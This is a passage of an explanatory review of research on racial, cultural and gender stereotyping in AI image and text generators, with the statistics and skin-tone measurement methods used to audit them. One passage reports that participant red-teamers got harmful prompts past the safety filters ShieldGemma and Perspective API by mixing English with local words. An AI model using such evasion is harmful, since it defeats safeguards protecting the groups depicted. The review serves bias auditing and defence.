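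Participants from all three countries recognised poverty as a stereotype. One participant who reviewed pictures of people spending their day in Peshawar had hoped for markets, frescoes and old woodwork, but what they "received was a dusty street with a few rickshaws". Pictures of the daily life of a Dalit person, from the group at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy, showed dirt and hardship. When the prompt described a Dalit family celebrating the festival of Diwali, the celebration looked upper-caste and showed nothing distinctively Dalit. A Dalit academic in the group objected to both depictions.

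Qadri and colleagues did not set out to measure how often any of this happens, and four pictures per prompt would be too few to do so. Almost half of the participants were academic researchers, and all spoke English. But their knowledge makes the study useful, because an outsider would probably have accepted the pictures of Heer Ranjha.

A much larger project has since collected failures of this kind. For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab. More than 500 participants deliberately tried to make image generators fail, a practice called red teaming. Each prompt returned 12 pictures from a mix of generators, and participants submitted the harmful ones with an explanation. This produced 26,139 pairs of prompts and pictures.

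Rastogi and colleagues distinguish ontological flattening from cultural erasure. Ontological flattening collapses a local concept into its nearest Western equivalent. A prompt for *vada pav*, an Indian potato snack in a bun, produced images of burgers and french fries, and the Hindu goddess Saraswati was shown with a guitar instead of her traditional *veena*. Cultural erasure replaces a group's visual markers with generic or wrong ones, which need not be Western. Performers of Yakshagana, a dance-drama from Karnataka, appeared as generic classical dancers without their distinctive costumes and make-up, and pictures of Diwali showed the imagery of Holi, a different festival. Adding more non-Western pictures to the training data might correct the images of *vada pav* but not those of Yakshagana, if most of the new pictures showed better-known Indian dances.

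The 26,139 pairs can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because participants were looking for failures and submitted only those they found. The categories are based on written comments that accompanied about 15 percent of the pairs. Hardly any of those comments came from Nigeria, so the researchers left that country out of this part of the analysis.

Ordinary users also encounter flattening. In *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it*, an interview study of disabled people who use generative AI, a woman named Ann says she asked ChatGPT for a Christmas graphic of Black women making ornaments and it gave her "the same type of black women". Ghosh and Caliskan had measured something similar. Their generated pictures of people from the United States, Britain or Germany varied at least ten times as much among themselves as those of people from Papua New Guinea, Egypt, Bangladesh or Ethiopia. Skin tones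 also became less varied between versions of Stable Diffusion.

### Who helps and who needs help

Poverty was the most common theme of demeaning depictions in the PLACES data. Participants asked for streets, homes and workplaces in their own regions and got dirty, impoverished scenes, sometimes when the prompt implied that the people were comfortably off. One participant reported that the prompt "South Indian street vendor" produced almost exclusively dark-skinned people. The generators may associate dark skin with low-paid work, or they may depict all South Indians as dark-skinned. Images of South Indian doctors would help distinguish these explanations, but the participant commented only on the vendor.

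The most detailed evidence on demeaning depiction comes from generated text. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) collected 500,000 very short stories from five language models (ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2) between August and November 2023. The prompts covered 50 everyday situations in school, at work, and among partners, friends and siblings, and none mentioned race, gender or sexual orientation.

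Each situation had two versions. One was neutral about power, such as an American student excelling in science class. The other had a dominant and a dependent character, such as an American star student mentoring a struggling student. Other pairs included a doctor treating a patient and someone paying the bill on a date. Each model wrote 1,000 stories for each of the 100 prompts.

Most characters had only a first name, so the researchers estimated race from names. They used the voter registrations of 27 million people in Florida, who had stated their own race, and added names from Wikipedia for Middle Eastern and Pacific Islander groups. A name counts towards each race in proportion to the people who bear it. Maria is 72.3 percent Latino in these data, so each Maria adds 0.723 to the count of Latino characters. For the neutral stories, they then calculated a representation ratio:

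representation ratio = group's share of characters / group's share of the US population

A ratio below 1 means the group appears less often than census figures would predict. White characters made up between 71.0 and 84.1 percent of the total, depending on the model and the setting, and their median ratio ranged from 1.25 to 1.34. Every other racial group had a median below 1, ranging from 0.22 for Middle Eastern and North African characters at work to 0.66 for Pacific Islanders at work. Characters with nonbinary pronouns appeared about a tenth as often as census figures would predict, and fewer than 3 percent of the romances involved anything other than a man and a woman.

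The stories with unequal characters included many more people from minority groups, mostly in the dependent role. The researchers measured this with a second ratio:

subordination ratio = group's share of dependent characters / group's share of dominant characters

A ratio above 1 means the group needs help more often than it gives help. The pattern is clearest in the counts for individual names.

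| Name | Group most associated with it | Star student | Struggling student | Dominant at work | Dependent at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | White | 10,925 | 5,939 | 6,822 | 5,193 |
| John | White | 5,239 | 3,005 | 9,659 | 2,872 |
| Maria | Latino | 364 | 13,580 | 333 | 4,087 |
| Juan | Latino | 12 | 2,213 | 0 | 186 |
| Jamal | Black | 40 | 211 | 1 | 154 |
| Amari | Black | 1,251 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
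| Priya | Asian | 52 | 21 | 0 | 490 |
| Ahmed | Middle Eastern | 0 | 134 | 0 | 46 |

The models wrote 75,000 stories about star students and struggling students. The struggling student was named Maria in about 18 percent of the stories, and the star student was named Maria in about 0.5 percent. Characters named Amari and Priya fared better in the school stories, but only PaLM 2 made them star students, and no model made either of them the dominant character in a story about work.

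Shieh and colleagues also calculated the ratio for each combination of race, gender, model and setting, using names with increasingly strong ties to one race. Asian, Black, Latino and Middle Eastern characters were subordinate in 104 of 120 combinations, and white characters in 1 of 30. The largest ratio was 1,308.6, for Latino male students in Claude 2.0's stories, but that figure depends on a tiny denominator. Shieh and colleagues report in a later summary that Claude made Juan a struggling student 1,380 times and a star student once, so a second star would have halved Juan's ratio. The direction of the result is beyond serious doubt, but "thousands of times more likely" is falsely precise.

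The plots add to the effect. In one of Claude's stories, John tutors Maria in Spanish, her native language. In another, Jamal, a father of three who has lost his job, can't feed his family until Sara, a social worker, arranges deliveries from a food bank. In 12 of the 13 stories that mentioned an Inuit person, that person was a sick patient. In 18 of the 19 cases where Native American characters were dominant, they were teaching a traditional hobby such as making dreamcatchers. Shieh and colleagues point out that such stories attribute people's difficulties to their foreignness or personality and never mention discrimination.

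Jamal's story resembles the pictures of dark-skinned poor people because the prompt asked only for a client in need and the model chose the name. However, Sarah needs help at work 5,193 times and Jamal 154 times. The stories lack Jamals who don't need help, so a Black name is a strong sign of need even though most needy characters aren't Black. The image generators' pictures directly show only that most of the poor people in them have dark skin. Someone who compared the two kinds of output by counting needy characters would wrongly conclude that the stories were harmless.

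The companies have replaced all five models since 2023, and the counts say little about how a current model would write the same stories.

### Girls drawn as older and women drawn as sexual

Adultification is the habit of seeing Black girls as older, more defiant and more sexually experienced than their white peers. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (Castleman and Korolova, 2025) tests language models and image generators for this bias.

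They first asked language models to rate girls of a named race from 1 to 5 on adultification traits such as "defiant" and "mature". Meta's Llama-3.1-70B gave Black girls an average of 4.83 and white girls 3.10, and every model except OpenAI's GPT-4o rated Black girls higher. But most models also rated Black girls higher for "sweet", "kind" and "gentle". Across models, the average gap was 0.62 points on the adultification traits and 0.43 on these other traits, so much of the adultification gap may reflect a general tendency to score Black girls higher.

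A second test never mentioned race. The model invented profiles for two girls with names such as Erin and Latasha, then decided, for example, which consequence each should face for acting out at school. Castleman and Korolova subtracted the share of white-named girls who received the harsher outcome from the share of Black-named girls who did:

bias = share of Black-named girls given the harsher outcome − share of white-named girls given it

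GPT-4o scored 0.16 for suspension rather than detention. If it suspended exactly one girl in each pair, it chose the Black-named girl 58 percent of the time. It scored 0.20 for deciding who should take a test for sexually transmitted infections, and zero for deciding who was guilty of a crime. GPT-4o was the only model that rated Black girls lower on the adultification traits when asked directly, so direct questions are a poor way to find this bias.

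For the images, 192 annotators estimated the ages of generated girls in dresses and rated how revealing their clothes were. The prompts differed only in race, age and an adjective about the girl's looks. With Meta's generator, annotators judged Black girls to be up to 2.2 years older than white girls of the same stated age and rated their clothes up to 0.27 points more revealing on a five-point scale. With Playground, the gaps reached 3.5 years and 0.77 points. The other two generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, showed no consistent difference.

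Ghosh and Caliskan found sexualised pictures of adult women by accident. Stable Diffusion's safety filter kept replacing pictures of women from certain countries with black squares, although the prompts had asked only for a front-facing photo. The researchers used software to score the remaining pictures from 0 to 1 for how sexually suggestive they were. Pictures of women from Venezuela averaged 0.77, Colombia 0.73, Peru 0.63 and Mexico 0.62, compared with 0.32 for the United States and 0.16 for the United Kingdom. For Venezuela, Colombia and Peru, the filter had removed 17 of 150 pictures before scoring, so the true averages would have been higher.

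They conclude that the generator sexualises women of colour, naming Latin American, Indian and Egyptian women. Their own scores support a narrower claim, that it sexualises mainly Latin American women. India's average of 0.39 was only slightly above that of the United States, and Egypt's 0.28 was below it. Ethiopia (0.14) and Japan (0.13) were below the United Kingdom.

### What a model adds and what a user orders

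When a user asks for a photo of a woman from Venezuela and gets a sexualised picture, the model has added the sexualisation. Models also add stereotypes to written descriptions of people from named groups. *Marked Personas* (2023) compared descriptions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with ones people wrote from the same prompts, and found more racial stereotypes in the models' descriptions.

In other cases, the user asks for the stereotype. The PLACES data contain both kinds of case, because participants were trying to get harmful pictures. One prompt reads "A fulani crook in a forest" (the Fulani are a West African people). If the generator draws a Fulani criminal, it has followed the prompt, and the open question is whether something should have stopped it. This differs from a case where the user asks for an ordinary street and gets a filthy one, because that user didn't ask for filth.

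Developers can only deal with demeaning images that nobody requested by changing what the generator draws, but they can try to block requests for such images with a filter. Filters work less well outside standard English. Rastogi and colleagues took prompts that mixed English with a local language and compared them with English translations. Of the prompts that the filter ShieldGemma flagged in English, about 39 percent passed in the original mixture. For another filter, Perspective API, the figure was about 25 percent. In one example, a request for a man serving raw pork in a mosque was flagged as unsafe in English but passed when it used the word *masjid* for mosque.

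Demeaning content made on request can reach a large audience. In late 2025, when a US government shutdown threatened food-stamp payments, AI-generated videos of Black women complaining angrily about losing their benefits spread on social media. Fox News's website reported on some of the videos as if the women were real, then rewrote the article and added a note about the error. The women in the videos fit the stereotype of welfare recipients that Brown-Iannuzzi and colleagues had found people held eight years earlier.

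These videos are weak evidence about what a video generator does by default, because their makers may have specified both the race and the complaint. If a maker typed only "a woman angry about losing her food stamps", the generator supplied the race. The video is equally demeaning to a viewer either way, but the distinction matters for deciding what to fix. Even the user's prompt may not show whether the generator supplied the race, since some systems rewrite what the user types and can add stereotypes.

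### Whether an ambiguous prompt is to blame

Some of these results may stem more from ambiguous prompts than from prejudice. One Ghanaian participant in PLACES asked for "An Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery". The Ewe are an ethnic group in Ghana and neighbouring countries, but "ewe" also means a female sheep, and the generator drew a white man operating on a sheep. This does not look like contempt for the Ewe. On this view, "a person" is ambiguous too, and because the image has to show some face, the face shown does not imply anything about who counts as a person.

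The double meaning of "Ewe" explains the sheep, but not why the surgeon was white. An ambiguous prompt forces a generator to choose, and if ambiguity were the only cause, its choices should vary. Across 3,200 pictures of unspecified people, they hardly varied by race. Whatever caused the mistake, a user who wanted a picture of an Ewe surgeon also didn't get one.

Qadri and colleagues took care to avoid ambiguous prompts. For instance, they wrote "People spending their day in Lahore" because they expected "A day in Lahore" to produce pictures of daylight. White people still appeared when the prompt described people eating street food in Lahore or children eating it in Varanasi, even though the people in such scenes are likely to be local.

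The objection is stronger against *Laissez-Faire Harms*, whose prompts asked for "an American star student who mentors a struggling student". Because "American" describes only the star, a model might reasonably make the struggling student a foreigner. That could explain some of the recent arrivals from Mexico and Cairo. It would not explain Jamal, unless the model also treated a Black American name as foreign. It also can't explain the neutral stories, in which "American" described the main characters and white names were still too common.

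Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, tested this explanation. They first found 9,710 stories among the original 500,000 that had a character from outside the United States. They then had a newer model, GPT-4.1 Nano, write 292,500 stories in which the dominant character came from one of 195 countries, such as "a star student from Iran". If the word "American" had caused the bias, the bias should have disappeared in these new stories.

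They report that the harm was greater when the prompt contained an American cue, but that a bias centred on the United States remained without one. So the wording was partly responsible, but it is hard to say how much because only 172 of the new stories (about 0.06 percent) included a foreign character, compared with 2 percent of the original stories. The drop could mean that "American" had led the 2023 models to include foreign characters, or that GPT-4.1 Nano writes different stories from those models. Running the old prompts on the new model would separate these explanations.

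## How skin tone is measured and an association tested

To show that a generator draws poor people with darker skin, a researcher has to rate the skin tone of each face as a number and then check that the numbers differ between prompts by more than chance would explain. Both steps can go wrong. In the first, a face's apparent race may influence the person rating it, and software that reads pixels may record a shadow as dark skin.

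### Scales that people judge by

Audits of face software long relied on the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin by how it reacts to ultraviolet light, from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which never burns. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, point out that Thomas Fitzpatrick created the scale with four types and added the two darkest later. A generated face has no reaction to ultraviolet light, so an annotator who gives it a Fitzpatrick type is judging its colour, which the scale was not designed to measure.

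The sociologist Ellis Monk designed the Monk Skin Tone scale, which has ten swatches from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). The annotator picks the swatch that best matches the person's skin.

Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, checked the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales against a colorimeter, a device held against the skin that measures its colour under a standard light. More than 1,700 volunteers rated their own skin, which ranged in perceptual lightness (L*) from about 30 to 70, where 0 is black and 100 is white. One Fitzpatrick step corresponded to 14.7 points of L* and one Monk step to 7.4, so the Monk scale picks up differences about half the size.

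A finer scale also gives annotators more chances to disagree. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026), annotators rated everyday photographs of 1,000 people on the Monk scale. They chose the same step 38.8 percent of the time and came within one step of each other 88 percent of the time. Lu (2025), in *TrueSkin*, tried the Monk scale with six annotators but switched to six broad categories because too few pictures produced a consensus.

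A one-step difference between two faces therefore means very little, but the same difference between the averages of several hundred faces can mean a lot if the annotators' errors are random and cancel out.

### From pixels to a number

Software can avoid these disagreements by measuring the colour directly. It usually converts the red, green and blue values of each pixel into CIELAB, a system designed so that equal distances between values look like roughly equal differences in colour. Its three values are L* for lightness, a* for how red rather than green a colour is, and b* for how yellow rather than blue it is.

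The individual typology angle (ITA) combines two of them:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

A higher angle means lighter skin, and a common rule is to count anything above 28° as light. The formula leaves out a*, so it ignores redness. It also combines lightness with yellowness, so two equally light faces can fall on opposite sides of the 28° cutoff.

Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, keep the two apart. They use L* for how light the skin is and the hue angle for whether it leans towards red or yellow:

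h* = arctan(b* / a*) × 180/π

An L* above 60 counts as light and a hue angle above 55° as yellow. Their procedure for a whole face has four steps.

1. Software marks which pixels are skin.
2. It converts those pixels to CIELAB and calculates L* and h* for each.
3. It sorts the pixels into five clusters and finds the most common L* and h* in each cluster.
4. It drops the two darkest clusters, which tend to contain beards and shadows, and averages the other three, giving larger clusters more weight.

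Suppose the surviving pixels of a generated face average red 180, green 130 and blue 100, a mid-brown. In CIELAB that is L* = 58.6, a* = 15.5 and b* = 23.8. The hue angle is arctan(23.8/15.5), or about 57°, and the ITA is arctan(8.6/23.8), or about 20°. By these thresholds the face is dark and yellowish.

Brighter lighting in a generated image could change the L* (lightness) measured for the same face. When Thong and colleagues used software to relight portraits, L* moved by up to 6 points while the hue angle stayed stable.

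| Measure | Original face | Same face, L* 6 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| L* (light above 60) | 58.6, dark | 64.6, light |
| Hue angle (yellow above 55°) | 57°, yellow | 57°, yellow |
| ITA (light above 28°) | 20°, dark | 32°, light |
| Closest Monk swatch | 6 | 6 |

Lighting alone moved the face from dark to light on two of the four measures. Averages of L* are therefore safer than counts of "light" and "dark" faces, because a small change near the threshold can alter a count greatly but an average only slightly.

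The hue angle is worth measuring as well because lightness alone hides some gaps. In CelebAMask-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity photographs, Thong and colleagues found that 25.6 percent of the faces were dark but only 6.3 percent were both dark and yellowish.

Wilson and colleagues applied this procedure to Stable Diffusion. They asked for a neutral background and daylight in every prompt to limit differences in lighting, and discarded pictures in which skin took up less than a tenth of the image. If the skin detector fails more often on dark skin, this step will discard more pictures of dark-skinned people, and the audit will understate how dark the skin in the output is. Schumann and colleagues tried a different detector and found that it missed parts of faces, particularly dark ones.

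L* also corresponds only partly to race. According to *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026), software classified most generated faces with an L* below 40 as Black. Thong and colleagues found that lightness separated white from Black people well in a set of studio photographs, but that the boundaries became less clear once they included other groups.

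### How large a difference people can see

An audit can find a difference in colour that no viewer would notice. The usual measure of how different two colours look is ΔE, and in its simplest form it is the distance between them in CIELAB:

ΔE = √[(L*₁ − L*₂)² + (a*₁ − a*₂)² + (b*₁ − b*₂)²]

The two versions of the face in the table differ only in L*, so their ΔE is 6. Wilson and colleagues use a more complicated formula for ΔE, CIEDE2000, which adjusts for the eye being less sensitive to some color changes than others. They treat a ΔE under 5 as hard to see, citing a 2022 study which found that facial skin tones this close are very similar or indistinguishable.

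A ΔE threshold of 4 is generous. *Skin Colour Does Not Define Ethnicity* cites research on artificial skin for facial prostheses, in which half of observers could see a difference of 1.1 on lighter skin and 1.6 on darker skin. Half still found the match acceptable at 3.0 on lighter skin and 4.4 on darker skin. These figures use the simple formula rather than CIEDE2000, so the comparison is rough, but they suggest that many people would see a ΔE of 4 if the two colours were side by side.

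However, viewers of generated pictures rarely compare patches of skin side by side. They see different people, often in different light. Even one person's skin varies. Cook and colleagues measured both sides of each volunteer's face and found an average ΔE of 3.5 between them. A difference under 5 between two separate portraits is probably hard to notice, even though the eye can detect it when the patches are side by side.

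Wilson and colleagues used ΔE mainly to measure variety. For each prompt, they averaged the skin tones and calculated how far each picture's tone was from that average. For a prompt that mentioned no stigma, the mean distance was 7.98 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.79 in version XL. They interpret a mean under 5 as a sign that viewers may not perceive much diversity. But two faces that are each 4.79 from the average, in opposite directions, are more than 9 apart, which most people would notice. The drop from one version to the other is better evidence of lost variety than the threshold.

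### Lighting misleads software, and race misleads people

Colour readings work well when the photographer controls the light, and badly otherwise. Matias and colleagues tested an existing program that assigns Monk steps from pixel colours. It was right on 12 percent of their everyday photographs, compared with 10 percent for guessing. In Lu's collection, which deliberately varies the lighting, ITA put 25 percent of pictures in the correct category out of six.

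Both tests require a person's true skin tone, which software has to infer by correcting for the lighting. An invented person has no true skin tone, so a measurement of apparent colour can't be wrong in quite the same way. But viewers also correct for lighting, so if a generator tends to put poor people in dim rooms and rich people in bright offices, L* will differ between the two groups even where viewers would say their skin tone was the same.

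People are much better at allowing for lighting. Cook and colleagues showed volunteers photographs of eight people, each taken with three cameras. Faces from one camera averaged 21.7 points of L* darker than faces from another, more than half the range of human skin, but the volunteers' ratings differed by less than a third of a step on the Monk scale.

The same volunteers also rated people who identified as Black about 2.1 Monk steps darker than people who identified as white when the colorimeter had measured the same lightness. Asian, Black, Hispanic and white raters all did this. The photographs showed only eight people, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but it appeared with all three cameras.

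Suppose a generator gave poor people features that viewers associate with Black people but left their skin colour unchanged. Measured lightness (L*) would show no difference, while human ratings could show a gap of up to two steps. The ratings would better reflect what the public sees, but they would be misleading as evidence of colorism, because the generator would have changed apparent race and not skin tone. An audit that reports both measures can distinguish a change in skin tone from a change in apparent race alone.

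Skin tone ratings also depend on where annotators live. Schumann and colleagues asked professional photographers in India and the United States to rate the same pictures. For one of the people pictured, the Indian photographers tended to choose steps 3 to 5 and the Americans steps 5 to 7. The researchers recommend ten annotators for each picture, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three.

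### Using a model as the annotator

Having ten people rate each picture is expensive, so Maurya and colleagues looked for a model that could rate skin tone instead. They tested three vision-language models on MST-E, a public set of 1,515 photographs that Schumann's team had made to train annotators. The photographs show 19 people in varied poses and lighting, and Monk himself assigned each person a step on his scale. For comparison, 60 volunteers recruited through posters at a Munich university each rated 108 pictures.

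The researchers measured the average distance from Monk's label, in steps. They also checked how often the annotator chose the right one of three groups: light (1–3), fair (4–6) or dark (7–10). Cohen's kappa adjusts that second figure for lucky guesses:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

| Annotator | Average error (steps) | Right group | κ |
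|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.93 | 81% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.98 | 79% | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.35 | 71% | 0.57 |
| Best human | 1.20 | 72% | 0.60 |
| Average of 60 humans | 1.46 | 59% | 0.34 |

GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, rated skin tone more accurately than every volunteer, and the researchers used it to rate more than 2,500 generated portraits. But the volunteers were a weak standard because they were untrained and worked alone. Schumann and colleagues had pooled ratings from 25 trained annotators in five countries for each MST-E picture, and the median rating was on average 0.78 steps from Monk's label across pictures taken in good and bad light. A trained panel seems to be at least as accurate as GPT-5 mini, although the two studies didn't score exactly the same pictures.

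The benchmark also contains only 19 people, so even thousands of ratings provide limited evidence about unfamiliar faces. MST-E has been public since 2023, so GPT-5 mini may have been trained on its pictures. The licence forbids this, but outsiders can't check whether it happened.

Maurya and colleagues acknowledge a further problem, which is that they tested the annotator on real photographs and then used it on synthetic faces. Whether this affects their conclusions depends on the kind of error. If GPT-5 mini rates every synthetic face half a step too dark, the error disappears when the researchers subtract one group's average from the other's:

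measured difference = true difference + (average error on high-income faces − average error on low-income faces)

Only an error that differs between the groups can distort the result. Clothing could cause such an error. An annotating model that associates shabby clothes with dark skin might rate a person in a torn coat darker than the same person in a suit, and the annotator's stereotype would then appear in the audit as bias in the generator. The error would have to be large to explain the whole result, because the income gaps in the audit ranged from 0.79 to 1.61 steps.

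Lu's results show how a model's errors could exaggerate a gap. About three quarters of the 7,299 pictures in that collection are generated, and five open vision-language models put between 40 and 49 percent of them in the right category. One of the models, Llama 3.2, often moved pictures from the two middle categories outwards, to "brown" or "light". Two groups that differed slightly in the middle of the scale could therefore appear far apart. GPT-5 mini is newer and stronger than these models, so its errors may be smaller or go in another direction.

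Researchers could test this directly by cropping the pictures so that the annotator sees only the face, or by editing the clothes and lighting of a generated portrait to see whether its rating changes. They could also have a trained panel rate a sample from each group.

### Whether two prompts really differ

Suppose 200 portraits from a high-income prompt average 4 on the Monk scale and 200 from a low-income prompt average 5. The simplest measure is the difference in means. Maurya and colleagues subtract the low-income average from the high-income one, which here gives −1. A negative number means the low-income faces are darker on average.

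A gap of one step is more striking if the faces within each group are alike. Cohen's *d* divides the difference by the typical spread:

d = (mean of high − mean of low) / √[(variance of high + variance of low) / 2]

If both groups have a standard deviation of 1, *d* is −1, which counts as large because the conventional threshold is 0.8 in either direction. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the same gap gives a *d* of −2. A generator that draws nearly identical people within each group will therefore have a large *d* even when the gap in skin tone is small. Since newer versions of Stable Diffusion draw less varied skin tones, a rise in *d* from one version to the next does not necessarily mean the gap has widened.

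Maurya and colleagues also report a correlation between the income in the prompt, coded 1 for high and 0 for low, and the Monk step. This adds less than it seems to. When the two groups are the same size, the correlation follows from *d*:

r = d / √(d² + 4)

A *d* of −1 always gives a correlation of about −0.45, so the agreement between the two figures doesn't strengthen the finding.

The earth mover's distance does add something. It adds up the differences between the two groups' cumulative shares at each step of the scale:

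EMD = Σₖ |F_high(k) − F_low(k)|

Here F(k) is the share of faces at step *k* or lighter. If some low-income faces became darker and others lighter, the changes could cancel out in the mean, but the EMD would still include both. In the audit by Maurya and colleagues, the EMD almost equalled the difference in means for all three generators, so the shift ran in one direction along the whole scale.

Counting light and dark faces can hide such a shift. Maurya and colleagues count steps 1 to 5 as light in part of their analysis, so a generator that drew every rich person at step 2 and every poor person at step 5 would show 100 percent light faces for both groups.

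Any of these figures could be partly luck. Researchers can estimate how much with a bootstrap. They draw a new sample at random from the pictures they have, allowing repeats, recalculate the result and do this thousands of times. If the middle 95 percent of the results all lie on one side of zero, chance is an unlikely explanation. Ding and colleagues' published figures can't be bootstrapped because they give only one Monk step for each composite face. Their "homeless person" is at step 8 and their "elite" at step 7, but without the individual portraits nobody can tell whether that gap is due to chance.

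A bootstrap accounts only for random variation between generated images. A thousand portraits from a single prompt show precisely how the generator responds to that wording, but not how it would respond to "broke", "destitute" or "on a low income". Maurya and colleagues reduced this problem by using 210 occupations, although all their prompts asked for a government identity photograph and described the person's family as high or low income.

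### Associations inside an encoder

Researchers can also test for the association without generating any images. They compare CLIP's embeddings (lists of numbers) by cosine similarity, which is higher for closer matches. Aylin Caliskan and colleagues introduced a test for associations between words in 2017, and researchers have since adapted it to images.

To test for the link with poverty, a researcher needs a set of dark-skinned faces, a set of light-skinned faces, phrases about poverty and phrases about wealth. Each face receives a score:

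s(face) = average similarity to poverty phrases − average similarity to wealth phrases

The effect size compares the two sets of faces:

effect size = (average s of dark faces − average s of light faces) / standard deviation of s across all faces

To check whether the effect could be due to chance, the researcher shuffles the faces between the two sets many times and counts how often a random split produces an effect at least as large as the observed one.

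The result depends on both the poverty phrases and the wealth phrases. Suppose every face has a similarity of 0.22 with the poverty phrases, while dark faces have a similarity of 0.20 with the wealth phrases and light faces 0.24. Subtracting the wealth similarity from the poverty similarity gives 0.02 for dark faces and −0.02 for light faces, which counts as an association between dark skin and poverty. But both groups are equally close to the poverty phrases. CLIP has linked light skin with wealth, which is a different stereotype. Publishing the average poverty and wealth similarities separately for each group would show which stereotype the model has learned.

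If the dark-skinned people in the test photographs wear cheaper clothes, the test may be measuring an association with the clothes rather than with skin tone. An association in the encoder also may not appear in the generated pictures, because the generator learns from its own training too. Wilson and colleagues describe a case where the encoder and the pictures do match. Earlier research had found that CLIP tends to group multiracial people with the more stigmatised side of their ancestry, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL drew multiracial people with dark skin. This is consistent with the encoder passing the pattern on, but a similar pattern in the generator's training pictures could also have produced it.

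### Searching for associations nobody listed

Someone has to suspect an association before any of these tests can check for it. A long list of identities helps. Wilson and colleagues tested 93 stigmatised identities that psychologists had compiled, but "working class or poor" was a single entry, so the list would miss a stereotype that appears only with "evicted" or "in debt".

OpenBias, a method that Moreno D'Incà and colleagues published in 2024, uses a language model to choose which attributes to test. The language model takes a large set of captions and proposes attributes that an image generator might skew, such as the age of a person at a desk, with a question and possible answers for each. The generator then makes pictures from the captions, and a vision-language model answers the questions. The score rises as the answers concentrate on one option, from 0 for an even split to 1 when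 every picture gets the same answer.

The method can detect bias only in the attributes that the language model proposes. The model is likely to propose gender for a caption about a nurse, because people have written so much about that stereotype, and less likely to propose an attribute for a stereotype that nobody has described. The vision-language model then has to identify the attribute correctly, and Lu's results suggest that at least some of these models are weak at identifying skin tone. The score also treats an even split as the ideal, a baseline that is disputed. A high score doesn't establish that skin tone is associated with poverty, because a generator that gave everyone light skin would score close to 1 for rich and poor people alike. Only a comparison between the two prompts would show whether poverty made any difference.

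Researchers can also look for associations inside the model. As a generator processes a prompt, it produces thousands of internal values that are hard to interpret one at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to express those values as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers can label a feature, for example as "dark skin" or "run-down street", by looking at the prompts or pictures that activate it most strongly. If adding the word "poor" to the prompt makes the dark-skin feature more active, they have found an association without listing it beforehand.

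Such a search can miss an association that the model spreads over many features, or one that the autoencoder failed to learn. The labels are guesses, and a feature called "dark skin" might respond to dim light instead. An active feature may also have no effect on the picture. To find out, the researcher has to turn the feature down and see whether the skin becomes lighter. These methods require access to the model's internal values, which companies rarely give for commercial generators.

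Any broad search also turns up false associations. If a researcher tests 1,000 possible associations and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false positive on each, about 50 will look real by chance even if none are. Retesting the apparent associations on a new set of pictures, generated after the search, can rule out most of the false ones.

People looking through the output can find patterns that no one had listed in advance. While checking their portraits, Maurya and colleagues noticed that some of the workers were children, most often in pictures from xAI's Grok 2 and apparently when the job title included a word such as "helper". They were measuring skin tone and had no test for age, so they could report the pattern but not how common it was.

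## What image generators draw when asked for poor people

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) were the first to report the link between poverty and dark skin in generated pictures, in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*. They gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "A photo of the face of", followed by one of ten descriptions such as "an attractive person", "a thug" or "a poor person", and generated 100 pictures for each. The poor people had dark skin and features that Americans stereotypically associate with Blackness. The researchers judged this by looking at the faces, without measuring their skin tone.

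Later studies added measurements, tested other generators and made better comparisons. Most found the same link between dark skin and poverty, but its strength depends heavily on how the prompt describes poverty. Words that mean "poor" have had a stronger and more consistent effect than the names of low-paid jobs.

### The first tests of the word "poor"

Bianchi and colleagues printed ten randomly chosen pictures for each description, but they don't report in their main text how many of the 100 poor people had dark skin. When they tried to correct the pattern by asking for "a white poor person", most of the faces still had darker skin, and the generator only added some features associated with whiteness, such as blue eyes. Without a count, it is hard to know whether "most" or the "almost all" reported by Science News Explores is more accurate.

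This result matters because the prompt specified the person's race, so the generator could not have been filling in a missing detail. It may have been bad at following instructions in general, though, since early generators often ignored an adjective or applied it to the wrong part of the picture. Researchers could check this by counting how often it drew dark skin when the prompt asked for white people but did not call them poor.

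Bianchi and colleagues also object to the request itself. They argue that poverty has no face, so a generator can only draw "the face of a poor person" by making dangerous assumptions about what poor people look like. On that view, no mix of skin tones would make the pictures right. But the objection applies equally to "a wealthy person", and it doesn't explain why the assumptions favour one skin tone.

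Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023), in *A Friendly Face*, tested the generators DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022. They took 16 pairs of opposite adjectives, including "poor" and "wealthy", from a psychological model of how people judge social groups. Each generator drew 12 portraits for each adjective and 24 of "a person". The three researchers labelled the skin in each portrait as darker, lighter or in between, and averaged their labels.

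All three generators drew mostly lighter-skinned people when the prompt had no adjective, but they drew darker-skinned men for "poor". In Midjourney, "poor" was the only adjective that strongly tended to produce them. DALL-E 2 drew darker-skinned men for "poor" even though OpenAI had already changed it to show more varied people when a prompt didn't describe them. Its default portraits were less uniformly light-skinned than those of the other two.

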